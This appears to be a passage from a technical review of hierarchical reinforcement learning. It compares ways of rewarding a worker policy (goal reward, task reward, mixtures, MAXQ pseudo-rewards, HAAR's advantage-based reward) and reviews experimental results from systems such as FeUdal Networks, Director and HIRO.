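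The 70 per cent threshold is meant to delay the goal reward until the players are competent, but it is tested on only 20 matches. A team that wins 60 per cent of its matches in the long run will pass about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues blame such lucky results for the unstable training at a 40 per cent threshold. The finished teams won only 46 per cent of their test matches, which suggests either that they seldom passed the 70 per cent threshold or that they played worse as α fell.

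Even with a task weight of α = 0.6, the reward for having a recognisable skill can also easily outweigh the task reward, except when someone scores. The classifier judges ten steps at a time. Keeping the ball for ten steps adds 0.006 to a player's reward, winning the ball back adds 0.06 and scoring a goal adds 0.6. A perfectly recognisable skill adds 0.4, compared with 0.1 if the classifier can only guess among four skills. The difference of 0.3 equals the reward for winning the ball back five times.

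This order of training reverses the one in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, in which the lower levels first learn to carry out commands and the managers then learn which commands serve the task. The difference comes from the commands. A subordinate can practise "go north" before anyone knows whether going north is useful, because the command already has a meaning. "Skill 2" means nothing until some behaviour becomes associated with it, and if the players began with the goal reward, the skill numbers might come to stand for whatever movements were easiest to tell apart. Yang and colleagues start with the task reward to try to associate the numbers with different ways of playing well.

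At α = 1.0, however, nothing rewards a player for behaving differently under different skill numbers. All the skills may become the same, and the goal reward would have to separate them later.

### Rewarding the subgoal only when the task succeeds

A worker whose reward is a weighted sum can earn the subgoal reward even when the task fails. *ARISE* (2026), which trains a language model to solve reasoning problems with the help of selected skills, prevents this. A correct answer earns 1 point, and using a selected skill earns another point only if the answer is also correct. The table compares this rule with reward hiding and with a simple sum, treating use of a selected skill as reaching the subgoal.

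| Outcome | Reward hiding | Sum with equal weights | *ARISE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the subgoal, fails the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the subgoal, completes the task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the subgoal, fails the task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches the subgoal, completes the task | 1 | 2 | 2 |

*ARISE* uses this rule to avoid reinforcing the use of skills that do not improve the model's reasoning. It only partly succeeds, because a model that uses an irrelevant skill on an easy problem and answers correctly still earns 2 points, more than it would earn by solving the problem without a skill.

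The rule also loses the main advantage of a goal reward, which is that the worker can learn before the task has ever succeeded. *ARISE* compares attempts within a group, and if they all fail, they all earn 0, whether or not they used a skill. Training then doesn't favor any attempt over another.

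## The case for paying the worker by the manager's estimate of progress

Some designers compute the worker's reward from the manager's value function, which estimates how much task reward is still to come, instead of using the raw task reward or rewarding the worker for reaching its subgoals. The worker then receives more reward for reaching states with higher estimated value, even if the task reward is far off and the manager has not set those states as subgoals.

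### Two exits from one room

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors and loses one point of task reward per move until it reaches a target outside. The near door is three moves from the agent and six from the target, while the far door is five moves from the agent and two from the target. The manager can order the worker to leave the room but cannot specify which door to use.

A worker that minimizes its penalty for leaving the room takes the near door, and the whole trip loses nine points instead of the seven it would lose through the far door. The worker does its own subtask perfectly but makes the overall result worse.

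Dietterich (2000) named this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. Dietterich's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most task reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. In the room with two doors, the recursively optimal policy scores −9 and the hierarchically optimal one scores −7.

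MAXQ subtasks learn from the task reward. The subtask "leave the room" loses a point for every move, but its value counts only the reward received until it ends. Adding task reward to a worker's reward therefore doesn't train the worker to finish in a state that is good for the rest of the task if the worker's return stops when its subtask ends.

The problem also disappears if each subtask can end in only one state, which is why, according to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed it. If the manager can specify the far door, it chooses the exit using its own values and leaves the worker no choice of exit. The object subgoals in h-DQN come close to this, but a direction in FeUdal Networks or a numbered skill leaves the worker many places to end up.

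Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors. If a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the robot may have no skill that opens it.

### Adding the value of the exit

A MAXQ programmer can correct the choice of door with a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward for ending the subtask in a particular state. In Dietterich's two-door example, pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 for the two exits make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal too. The same numbers work here because they equal the total reward for getting from each door to the target.

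The pseudo-reward affects only the subtask's own choices. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that MAXQ's learning algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and guides the subtask's policy, while the other excludes it so that values at the level above still include only real task reward. But the programmer has to guess how good each exit is, which may require knowing how to solve the rest of the task.

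Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have the agent learn this value instead. Their agents follow a partial program, in which the programmer writes some of the behaviour and leaves other choices open. They divide the value of an action into three parts:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward while the action runs, Q_c is the reward from the end of the action to the end of the subtask, and Q_e is the reward after the subtask ends. MAXQ uses only Q_r and Q_c.

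| First step towards | Q_r | Q_c | Q_e | MAXQ's value | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −1 | −2 | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Far door | −1 | −4 | −2 | −5 | −7 |

Dietterich left out the exit value because a subtask that ignores what comes later can also ignore much of the state. For example, a robot's best route to a door may not depend on what it is carrying, so it can learn a single route and use it for every load. Once the exit value counts, the best door depends on where the target is, so the subtask has to take the target into account. Dietterich concluded that subtasks must be defined by their end conditions for this kind of simplification to work, despite the risk that the resulting policy will be only recursively optimal.

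Andre and Russell show that the conflict is less severe than that, since their method ignores much of the irrelevant state and still reaches hierarchical optimality. On two variants of Dietterich's taxi task, they report that it learns better policies faster and that its skills transfer from one problem to another. Keeping the exit value separate helps explain how the method can ignore state and still be hierarchically optimal. Moving the target changes the values beyond the doors but not the penalty for walking to each door.

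### The reward in HAAR

Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, apply a similar idea to simulated robots. In their system, HAAR, the manager picks a numbered skill and the worker carries it out for k steps. The manager's reward for the interval, r_h, is the sum of the task rewards in those steps. If V is the manager's value function, s the state at the start of the interval and s′ the state at the end, the manager's advantage is

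A = r_h + γV(s′) − V(s)

Strictly, the advantage is an average over everything that might happen in the interval, but Li and colleagues estimate it from the one outcome that did happen. They then divide it equally among the worker's steps:

r_worker = (r_h + γV(s′) − V(s)) / k

In the room with two doors, let k be 5, ignore discounting, and suppose the manager's current value estimate at the start is −8. A worker that reaches the far door in five moves has collected a reward of −5 and is two moves from the target, so V(s′) is −2. The advantage is −5 − 2 + 8 = 1, and the worker receives 0.2 per move. A worker that takes the near door and walks two moves beyond it has also collected −5, but it is still four moves from the target, so V(s′) is −4. The advantage is −5 − 4 + 8 = −1, and the worker receives −0.2 per move. V(s′) serves as the exit value, so neither the programmer nor the manager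 has to specify which door is better.

The worker receives this reward at every step, but its value is the same throughout an interval. If four moves in an interval were useful and one was a mistake, all five get the same reward. The worker can learn to avoid the mistake only by comparing many intervals.

A HAAR worker could not learn to prefer the far door, because in the experiments it observes only the robot's own body and the number of the chosen skill. The manager also has a 20-ray range sensor that detects walls and the target. The worker can still learn from the task reward to make skill 2 a sharper turn if sharper turns tend to help, but the manager has to decide when to use skill 2.

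### Why a better worker should mean a better task score

Li and colleagues argue that a worker that increases its own reward also increases the task return. The main step is that the value terms cancel over an episode. With three intervals, V₀, V₁ and V₂ as the manager's values at the start of each, and nothing to come after the third, the discounted sum of advantages is

(r₁ + γV₁ − V₀) + γ(r₂ + γV₂ − V₁) + γ²(r₃ − V₂) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ − V₀

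The right-hand side is the task return minus V₀, the old pair of policies' expected return from the start. V₀ does not depend on the new worker, so the worker that collects the largest sum of advantages also produces the largest task return.

The argument needs several conditions:

- Only one level changes at a time. If the manager changes while the worker learns, V describes a pair of policies that no longer exists.
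- Each level's learning algorithm reliably improves that level's own objective.
- Both discount factors are close to 1 and k is not very large. The manager discounts once per interval and the worker once per step, so their sums agree only if the worker's discount over k steps is close to the manager's discount over one interval.

In practice, Li and colleagues update both levels from the same batch of experience. On one maze, this reached the same final success rate as strictly alternating the updates, with about half the training.

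The condition on k is more doubtful. Li and colleagues describe it as met in typical scenarios, but they set both discount factors to 0.99 and use long intervals. To help the robot explore, they start with the longest intervals and shorten them during the first half of training, from 100 steps to 10 for a four-legged "ant" and from 1,000 to 500 for a swimming robot. The manager discounts a reward one interval later to 99 per cent of its size. The worker discounts it to 90 per cent when k is 10, 37 per cent when k is 100 and less than 1 per cent when k is 500. The proof therefore fits the ant's later training reasonably well but does not fit the swimmer's training at all. A worker that discounts this heavily still has a useful reward, since V(s′) already includes the manager's estimate of the distant future, but the guarantee no longer applies.

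### Maze results and transfer

Li and colleagues tested HAAR on two C-shaped mazes, one for the ant and one for the swimmer, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target. In a third task, the ant earned a point for each piece of food, lost one for each bomb it touched, and lost 10 if it fell over.

The most informative comparison is with SNN4HRL, an earlier method that started from the same pre-trained skills as HAAR but froze them and trained only the manager. Over five runs per task, HAAR learned faster and reached a higher final level on all three tasks. In the swimmer maze, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. A policy without a hierarchy almost never succeeded in either maze, and in the food task it learned to stand still to avoid falling.

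This shows that adapting the skills with the advantage reward is better than keeping them fixed. It doesn't show that the advantage reward is better than the raw task reward or a mixture, because Li and colleagues did not train a HAAR worker on either. They also ran the subgoal systems HIRO and HAC on the ant maze, where both performed like the policy without a hierarchy. Li and colleagues had removed the robot's coordinates from its observations, so neither system could properly measure the robot's distance from a subgoal. This comparison supports HAAR where no good distance measure is available.

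Li and colleagues tested transfer by moving policies trained in the ant maze to a mirror image of it and to a spiral. Transferring both the manager and the worker gave a higher success rate from the start, especially in the spiral, which calls for a similar path. Transferring only the worker also made learning much faster than starting from scratch. The worker's narrow view probably helped by preventing it from memorising a route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the manager might have memorised one even without coordinates, because the maze was simple enough for it to work out its position from the walls.

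HAAR depends on having reasonable skills before this training begins. In a maze with a distant reward, the manager's values are nearly the same everywhere until the system first reaches the target, so the advantages carry little information about which way to go. A worker rewarded for reaching subgoals can learn during that period. Li and colleagues therefore pre-train six skills with SNN4HRL's method, which rewards speed and makes the skills distinguishable. In the ant maze, HAAR beat SNN4HRL even when it started with random skills, but it did better with pre-trained ones, and Li and colleagues write that the choice of starting skills has "a dramatic influence on performance".

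### What the worker no longer earns

HAAR does not reward the worker for any particular behavior when the manager picks, say, skill 3. Li and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the designer does not have to define a space of subgoals or a way to measure distance in it. But it also leaves subgoal attainment undefined, since there is no stated aim to compare the robot's behavior with. In the ant maze, training turned one of the pre-trained skills into a right turn and another into forward movement, because those were useful there.

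The worker is also penalized for the manager's mistakes. Suppose the manager picks a skill that goes left when the target is on the right, and the worker goes left flawlessly. The advantage is negative, so training makes the worker less likely to go left under that skill, which is the problem reward hiding is meant to prevent. The advantage cannot distinguish a bad order from bad execution because both lead to the same worse-than-expected state.

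HAAR's reward does nothing to keep the skills different from one another, so the method relies on limiting what the worker can observe. If the worker could see the maze, it might learn to solve the task in the same way under every skill number. Since it sees only its own body, the skill number is its only information about where to go. FeUdal Networks uses a layer without a bias for the same purpose, to keep the worker dependent on the manager.

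Errors in the manager's estimates can also distort the worker's reward, though they partly cancel. Suppose the manager overrates a dead end. The worker then earns too much for entering it and too little for leaving. These two errors would cancel fully if both levels discounted at the same rate. With HAAR's discount factors, the worker keeps about 9 per cent of the excess reward when the skill length k is 10, 63 per cent when it is 100 and 99 per cent when it is 500. The manager's errors are likely to be largest early in training, when HAAR's skills are also longest.

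### Advantage rewards for teams

The best evidence on how this reward compares with the alternatives comes from *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Marzi, Alippi and Cini train many agents under a shared manager, with a layer of sub-managers in some tasks. Neighbouring agents at the same level can also exchange messages. In the two-level version, each worker's reward is the manager's advantage for the goal it sent to that worker, divided over the steps the goal lasts.

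With three levels, the manager sets a goal for each sub-manager, which sends K rounds of goals to its workers before the manager chooses again. Each round lasts α steps. The rewards are

r_sub-manager = A_manager / K + the worker's task reward over the next α steps

r_worker = A_sub-manager / α

The sub-manager needs the extra task reward because the manager's advantage is one number for the whole period, the same for every goal sent to any worker, and so cannot be used to tell which goals helped. The workers receive no raw task reward. Marzi, Alippi and Cini extend HAAR's argument to these rewards under similar conditions, and like Li and colleagues they train all levels at once in practice.

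The main test puts ten agents in a grid with food. An agent that eats food earns a reward immediately. If it carries the food to a landmark instead, it earns nothing, but the episode lasts longer for everyone. An episode starts with 100 steps and can grow to 500. Delivering a larger item, which takes two agents to pick up, adds 20 steps. In the exploration task, robots earn reward for being the first to visit valuable squares.

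Marzi, Alippi and Cini changed only the workers' reward. The table gives average returns over eight runs for the food task and six for exploration.

| Workers' reward | Food, easy | Food, medium | Food, hard | Exploration, 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage only | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 | 121 |
| Advantage plus task reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 | 117 |
| Task reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 | 117 |

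In the hard version of the food task, adding the raw task reward removed almost all the benefit of the advantage. A likely reason is that the mixture counts the reward for eating twice, once inside the advantage and once directly, but counts the manager's estimate of the future only once. Delivering food is rewarded only through that estimate. In the medium version, the mixture's returns had a standard deviation of 435, so some runs probably learned to deliver food while others did not.

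The mixture did best in the easy version, though the results there overlap, and the workers' reward made little difference to the exploration scores. The advantage reward therefore seems to matter most when the immediate reward conflicts with the long-term result. Marzi, Alippi and Cini modified the food task to create that conflict, so it shows the method at its best. They also tested only one mixture and no worker rewarded purely for following its goal, so the table provides little evidence about reward hiding.

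When the sub-managers in the exploration task lost their share of the raw task reward, the return with seven robots fell from 121 to 67. A translated reward was enough for the workers, but the sub-managers also needed some of the raw reward. Marzi, Alippi and Cini also found that returns fell when they removed the value terms, the equivalent of the exit value, from the workers' reward. Including values from too far ahead also lowered returns, probably because the robots had by then come under other sub-managers.

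The method did less well on *StarCraft* battles, where two methods without a hierarchy had the best win rates. All agents in these battles receive the same team reward, so the manager has to infer how much each one contributed before its advantages can be useful for judging an individual agent. Marzi, Alippi and Cini had not tuned the system for this game.

### What an equilibrium promises

The arguments for HAAR and its team version concern the direction of learning but do not show where it ends. Dietterich had complained that Dayan and Hinton's original feudal algorithm did not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. Manenti and Iannelli prove that their version of feudal Q-learning converges if, among other conditions, both policies change smoothly with their value estimates, keep exploring, and gradually settle on the actions they rate highest.

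Their theorem does not directly cover the advantage reward, because it requires a worker reward that depends only on the worker's state and action. The advantage also changes whenever the manager's estimates change.

The two levels converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. In the room with two doors, suppose the worker earns a reward for leaving and discounts later rewards. Its best policy is then to take the near door. The manager has no better order to give, because it can only order the worker to leave. The system therefore stays at −9, although −7 is possible. The theorem would also apply if a designer rewarded the worker for standing still, and the agent would then never leave the room.

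Manenti and Iannelli also state that the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the manager as leader. In such an equilibrium, the leader commits to the policy that is best for it, given that the follower will respond with its own best policy. This would be a stronger guarantee, since the manager would get the most task reward possible from a worker with that reward.

The two equilibria may not always coincide. The worker's return in feudal Q-learning continues past the current subgoal, so its behaviour depends on which subgoals the manager sets next. Suppose the manager benefits if the worker finishes in a certain doorway. It could attract the worker there by committing to set easy subgoals once the worker arrives. But at that point a harder subgoal might earn more task reward, and a manager that treats the worker's policy as fixed would set the harder one. The worker would then have no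 reason to prefer the doorway. Manenti and Iannelli's proof assumes that the manager's best commitment is also its best reply to a fixed worker policy, which is false here.

Even a true Stackelberg equilibrium would leave the score at −9 in the room with two doors, because the manager has only one order to give. The task reward the system earns still depends on which subgoals the manager can set and what the designer rewards the worker for. In Manenti and Iannelli's maze, the hierarchy eventually matched the return of ordinary Q-learning, but their theorem does not guarantee this elsewhere.

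## What experiments show about scores and reuse

Researchers have compared workers with and without the task reward in at least five hierarchical systems. In all five, adding task reward to the worker's goal reward raised the score or shortened training. Without task reward, some workers were almost useless, while others could solve most of their tasks.

### Removing the task reward

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a version of FeUdal Networks whose worker learned from the goal reward alone. It scored below the full system but above the other versions. Of these, one used absolute positions instead of directions as subgoals, another trained the manager with a standard learning rule, and a third dropped the goal reward and trained the manager through the worker's actions.

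Each method's curve shows the average score of the best five of 100 experiments with randomly drawn settings. The curves therefore show how well each method can do with good settings, rather than how well it usually does. Picking the best runs also picks good values of the goal weight α, which the goal-only worker doesn't have, so part of the full system's lead may come from tuning this extra setting.

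Withholding the task reward from workers hurt performance much more in feature control. Dilokthanakul and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Frostbite*, *Q\*bert* and *Private Eye*, with four runs for each setting. Workers without task reward did very poorly. Dilokthanakul and colleagues had expected this, because a worker limited to following a few subgoals can learn only a few behaviours.

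In the simulated sports game, Yang and colleagues trained teams of three against a scripted opponent, with five runs per method. The version without the team's reward won the fewest matches. Players with the mixed reward performed about as well as two flat methods, within the margin of error. They describe the weakest version as having no access to extrinsic rewards, so its upper policies may not have received the team's reward either. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the worker's reward.

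The most successful version in that experiment used two subtasks that Yang and colleagues wrote by hand, with neither the mixture nor the skill classifier. One subtask gave a player a point for scoring a goal, and the other gave a point for taking the ball from an opponent. Goals also earn the team a point, so the first subtask still gave players part of the task reward, but only for their own goals.

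Director's goal-only worker did far better than those in feature control and skill discovery. Hafner and colleagues compared it with a worker that learned from both goal and task rewards on 55 Atari games, 20 robot-control tasks with images as input, the survival game *Crafter* and several 3D environments. The goal-only version learned successfully in all of them but scored somewhat below DreamerV2, the flat agent that Director builds on. With the task reward added, Director matched DreamerV2 and had a higher median score on the Atari games. Hafner and colleagues conclude that giving the worker task reward is "not as important as expected".

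Matching DreamerV2's scores is weak evidence that the hierarchy helped, because Director's mixed worker uses the same learning algorithm as DreamerV2 and could do about as well while ignoring its subgoals. These benchmarks also rarely need long-term planning, so a flat agent already does well on them.

Tasks that do need such planning are a better test of the goal-only worker. In one set, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze using its own camera, with a reward only while it touches the target. In another, the agent must step on up to six coloured pads in the right order. Over five runs per task, DreamerV2 solved only the smallest of the four mazes and sometimes found the right order for three pads. Director's goal-only worker succeeded in every maze and with every number of pads. Hafner and colleagues did not report results for the mixed worker on these tasks, so it is unclear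 whether task reward would have helped or hurt.

Manenti and Iannelli tested feudal Q-learning in one small grid maze with several values of ζ, the worker's weight on the task reward. The system converged sooner with ζ above zero than with ζ = 0. However, they had not optimised the other settings, and speeding up the manager's learning also made the system converge sooner, up to a point. Better tuning might therefore give some of the same benefit without any task reward for the worker.

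### Removing the goal reward

A mixture may beat the goal reward alone because the task reward would have been enough by itself. Checking this also requires a worker that receives only the task reward.

In the feature-control experiments, setting β = 1 removed the goal reward. The worker still received the subgoal as an input but earned nothing for following it, and the system scored about the same as the flat baseline. The two-level structure therefore didn't help by itself, and any gain at other values of β came from the goal reward. The version of FeUdal Networks without a goal reward did worse than the full system, but Vezhnevets and colleagues had also changed how its manager learned, so the effect of the reward is harder to isolate.

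*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) makes a more recent comparison using simulated deliveries in Shanghai and Chengdu. For each order, the manager favours either drones or ground vehicles, and the worker then chooses a particular vehicle. The worker earns the task reward, plus a bonus if its choice matches the manager's preference or a penalty if it doesn't. Removing the bonus and penalty lowered performance in both cities.

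The delivery experiment did not include a goal-only worker. If the manager favoured drones, any drone would earn such a worker the same bonus, so it would have no reason to choose one that is near the pick-up point or has enough battery.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared systems at the two extremes. In one, the manager switches among five workers that all learn from the task reward. In the other, HIRO, the worker learns only from reaching subgoals. HIRO did best on their four tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to navigate or push blocks, with five runs per task. The difference in reward may not fully explain this result, because HIRO's manager can also set a precise change in position, while the other manager can only choose one of five workers.

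### Weights in between

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tested β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The version with learned features did best at 0.75 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Frostbite*, and was competitive at that setting on the other two games. At 0.25, it fell below the flat baseline on *Q\*bert*, where rewards are frequent. They conclude that too much influence from the manager can hurt performance when the task already provides plenty of feedback.

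The reward sizes help explain this result. To earn as much as one point of task reward, a worker must follow its subgoal perfectly for sixty steps at β = 0.75 but for fewer than seven at β = 0.25, where the subgoal's relative weight is nine times as large.

Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a similar sweep for FeUdal Networks, fixing the learning rate and varying only the goal weight α between 0 and 1. Higher values of α clearly went with higher scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, two games that require long-term reasoning and on which the full system strongly outperformed the flat agents. On other games, the best value could be lower. The goal reward may therefore matter most when the important rewards are far away, though two games are not much evidence.

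Vezhnevets and colleagues tested nothing between equal weights (α = 1) and a goal-only worker, so the best α for *Gravitar* and *Amidar* could be above 1.

In skill discovery, Yang and colleagues varied the win rate a team needed before the task weight began to fall, with three runs per setting. Higher thresholds gave higher and more stable win rates. Lowering the weight in smaller steps also helped. Both changes keep the worker learning mainly from the team's reward for longer, so the gains may come from more task reward. They may also come from the worker's reward changing more slowly, which is the reason Yang and colleagues give for the benefit of smaller steps.

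| System | What the manager can choose | Goal reward only | Mixed reward | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | A direction in a learned space | Below mixed, above the other variants | Best | Worse, but the manager's training also changed |
| Feature control | 32 features, or 36 screen patches and a free option | Very poor | Best at three to one in favour of the task | About the same as a flat agent |
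| Skill discovery | 4 or 8 numbered skills | Worst | Level with flat methods | No separate test |
| Director | About 17 million codes for states | Solves many tasks, somewhat below DreamerV2 | Matches DreamerV2 | No test |
| Feudal Q-learning | A tile in the maze | Slower to converge | Faster to converge | No test |
| Air-ground delivery | Drone or ground vehicle | No test | Best | Worse |

### What the subgoals can express

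The results in the table may differ because a worker needs the task reward more when its subgoals leave out more of the task. For example, a worker told only to leave a room needs some other signal to choose the right door.

The goal-only workers did roughly better when their manager had more subgoals to choose from. Director's worker did well. Its manager fills eight slots with one of eight symbols each, so it can choose among 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, subgoals every 8 steps. FeUdal Networks' goal-only worker did moderately well, and its range of subgoals is in between. The manager can choose any direction, but the worker receives it as only 16 numbers, and a direction doesn't specify where to stop. The goal-only workers in feature control and skill discovery did badly. Feature control has at most 37 options every 100 steps, and skill discovery has four or eight every 10 steps.

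However, some systems with few subgoals also do well without the task reward. The h-DQN worker learned only to reach a handful of objects, such as the key and the ladders, yet the system opened the door in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ahilan and Dayan's listener had 12 possible landmarks and did much better with a goal reward than with the shared task reward. In both cases, the designers had picked subgoals that the task required, and Yang and colleagues' two hand-written subtasks are similar. It therefore seems more important for the manager to have the right subgoals available than to have many.

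Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, state this more precisely. Suppose the system compresses each target state into a code, and the worker sees only the code. They call the compression control-sufficient if two targets can share a code only when the same actions are best for both of them. In symbols, with φ as the compression, s as the present state, g and g′ as two targets, and Π\* as the set of best actions:

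φ(s, g) = φ(s, g′) implies Π\*(s, g) = Π\*(s, g′)

Suppose an agent stands midway between two doors. Both doors have the same value, so a compression based on value alone may give them the same code. The worker then can't tell whether to go left or right. Wibault and colleagues identify this problem in an earlier method, HIQL, and argue that it limits how good the resulting policy can be.

Their own method learns the code together with the worker's action values. If going left is good for one target and bad for another, a code shared by both targets cannot predict both values, so training pushes their codes apart. The method also trains the code to predict the manager's action values, which tends to remove details that don't matter to the manager. On simulated movement and manipulation tasks, it outperformed the methods they compared it with and made progress on some tasks where all the others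 failed.

The worker in this method learns only from subgoals. The results therefore support the idea that missing distinctions limit a goal-only worker's performance, but Wibault and colleagues did not test whether adding task reward would make up for them.

More detailed subgoals can also make learning harder. Wibault and colleagues point out that if a subgoal specifies an entire state, the same movement in two places counts as two different subgoals, so the system learns less from each example. When Hafner and colleagues had Director's manager choose all 1,024 numbers of a goal directly, it worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with rarer rewards, probably because the manager had too much to learn.

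Rich subgoals can also give a goal-only worker a learning signal very close to the task reward. In *Pong*, Director's manager often sets a screen with a higher score as the goal, and the worker reaches it by outplaying the opponent. In one of the 3D environments, the goal is the animation that appears whenever the agent collects a reward. The worker receives no task reward directly in either case, but its goal reward depends on much the same events. This may partly explain Director's good results without giving the worker task reward.

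The comparisons above come from systems with different tasks and learning algorithms, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. A better test would vary the subgoals and the worker's reward separately within one system. For example, feature control could use 4, 36 or 400 screen patches, with and without task reward at each number. If the explanation is right, task reward should help less as more patches make the subgoals more precise.

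### Gains that do not need a manager

In a November 2017 update to their paper, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reinterpreted its main result. They had presented *Montezuma's Revenge* as the best example of their hierarchical agent's advantage, but had found that a flat agent with the same mixture of task reward and feature-control reward did about as well on that game. In the update, they attribute the advantage mainly to the useful features that the goal reward helps the network learn, and say that the manager's decisions do not contribute significantly.

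The sweep over β still shows that a mixed reward can beat either reward alone. But an agent without a manager got a similar benefit, so the sweep no longer shows that a worker benefits from having a manager's subgoals as well as the task reward. The update covers only one of the four games, so the manager may still have helped in *Frostbite*. However, the *Frostbite* result also depended on an unrelated setting, the length of the training sequences. When Dilokthanakul and colleagues trained the network on sequences of 100 steps instead of 20, the score in *Frostbite* fell to the level of the flat baseline, while the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose sharply.

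Using a different method, Nachum, Tang and colleagues similarly found that a flat agent had little need of a hierarchy once it had good experience to learn from. In their robot tasks, flat agents made almost no progress while HIRO did well. In one experiment to find out why, they trained a flat agent on data that came 30 per cent from HIRO and 70 per cent from the agent's own attempts. The agent also learned from the sum of the next few rewards instead of one reward at a time. It did about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

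They then tried to produce such experience without any hierarchy. In Explore & Exploit, one flat policy learns the task and another learns to reach positions chosen at random rather than by a manager. The system switches between them at intervals, choosing the task policy 80 per cent of the time, and both learn from all the data. This method matched HIRO on all but one task. Another method, which switches among five policies that all learn the task, also matched HIRO on all but one.

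Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped in these tasks mostly because it improved exploration. A robot that heads for one position for several steps covers more ground than one that makes a new random choice at every step. They limit this conclusion to the systems and tasks they tried and note that hierarchy might still help with transfer, which they did not test.

Explore & Exploit also suggests another way to use both rewards, which is to give each one to a separate policy rather than give one worker a mixture. The task policy learns from the goal-reaching policy's experience, so it benefits from the exploration without having to trade its own reward against reaching positions. Performance dropped when Nachum and colleagues combined the two policies in one network with separate outputs.

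Their explanation differs from that of Dilokthanakul and colleagues, who credit better features. Under both explanations, a reward for reaching or changing something can raise the score even if the target is not well chosen. An experiment on a mixed worker should therefore include a flat agent with the same reward mixture, as the feature-control update did. Without one, a higher score could come from the subgoals or just from learning from an additional reward.

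The delivery system illustrates the second possibility. Its task reward includes extra points for matching an order to a vehicle and for collecting the order, as well as points for delivering it. Removing these extra points reduced performance more than removing the reward for following the manager, so frequent feedback on the task was more important than feedback on the subgoals.

Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, found something similar in a game where an agent must read instructions to defeat monsters. The manager selects one sentence every ten steps, and the worker sees the sentence but gets no reward for following it. The worker's reward is the task reward plus one-tenth of a second number, produced by a network that learns to predict the task reward. Removing this prediction from the training of both levels significantly lowered the win rate. Removing it from the manager's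 training alone made little difference, so the benefit seems to have come from using it to train the worker.

Zhang and colleagues never removed the task reward, so they did not compare the mixed and goal-only designs. Their results do suggest that a worker with the task reward may still learn slowly if that reward is rare, and that a denser version of the same reward can help even if it isn't tied to a subgoal.

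### Reward scale and tuning

The best reward weights for one system are a poor guide to another. Feature control did best with three times as much weight on the task as on the subgoal, while Director's mixed worker gives the goal twice the weight of the task. Director divides each return by a running estimate of how much that return varies before combining them, so its two-to-one ratio describes the relative influence of the two rewards better than feature control's raw weights do.

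The comparisons also differ in how much tuning each worker received. Dilokthanakul and colleagues chose β = 0.75 after seeing the results on the games they report. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for every task, which avoids that problem, but they tried only one mixture. Their goal reward may also favour the goal-only worker, since they chose it for a design in which the worker learns only from that reward.

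Yang and colleagues tuned the settings for the two flat methods, then reused the shared ones in their own system. They separately chose the settings that control how the task weight changes. A worker without the team's reward might have needed different settings, such as more skills or a different duration for each. Its poor result is therefore good evidence that this system needs the team's reward under these settings, but weaker evidence about workers that learn skills in general.

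These problems probably do not explain the largest differences. Feature control without task reward did very poorly in all four games, and even with better tuning, its workers probably could not learn to "take the key" from rewards for changing part of the screen. The smaller differences, such as those between mixed workers with different weights, are less certain.

### Reuse after a change

The transfer tests on these systems show that a trained hierarchy can be useful in a new situation. None of them varied the worker's access to the task reward, so they do not show whether a goal-only worker is easier to reuse than a mixed one.

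Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FeUdal Networks with each action lasting four frames, then continued training with each action lasting one. They adjusted the discount factors and lengthened the manager's horizon from 10 steps to 40 so that it covered the same amount of game time. The transferred system learned better than one trained from scratch in every game they tried. It also beat a flat agent put through the same change. The flat agent benefited from its earlier training only in *Ms. Pacman*.

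Since the game's rewards stayed the same, a mixed worker should have an advantage in this test. Reusing such a worker becomes risky when the old rewards disappear or move.

Manenti and Iannelli moved the rewarded target to a different room and trained feudal Q-learning for another 10,000 episodes. The pre-trained system converged after about 6,816 episodes, 21 per cent fewer than the about 8,620 needed by a system trained from scratch on the new target. It also reached a better final return and varied less between runs.

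This saving does not count the earlier training. The agent learned the first target in about 886 episodes, and adding those would bring the total to about 7,700, still fewer than starting from scratch. But the first phase lasted 5,000 episodes, which brings the total to about 11,800. Pre-training therefore saves time if the agent needs to learn the first task anyway, or if it can stop soon after learning it.

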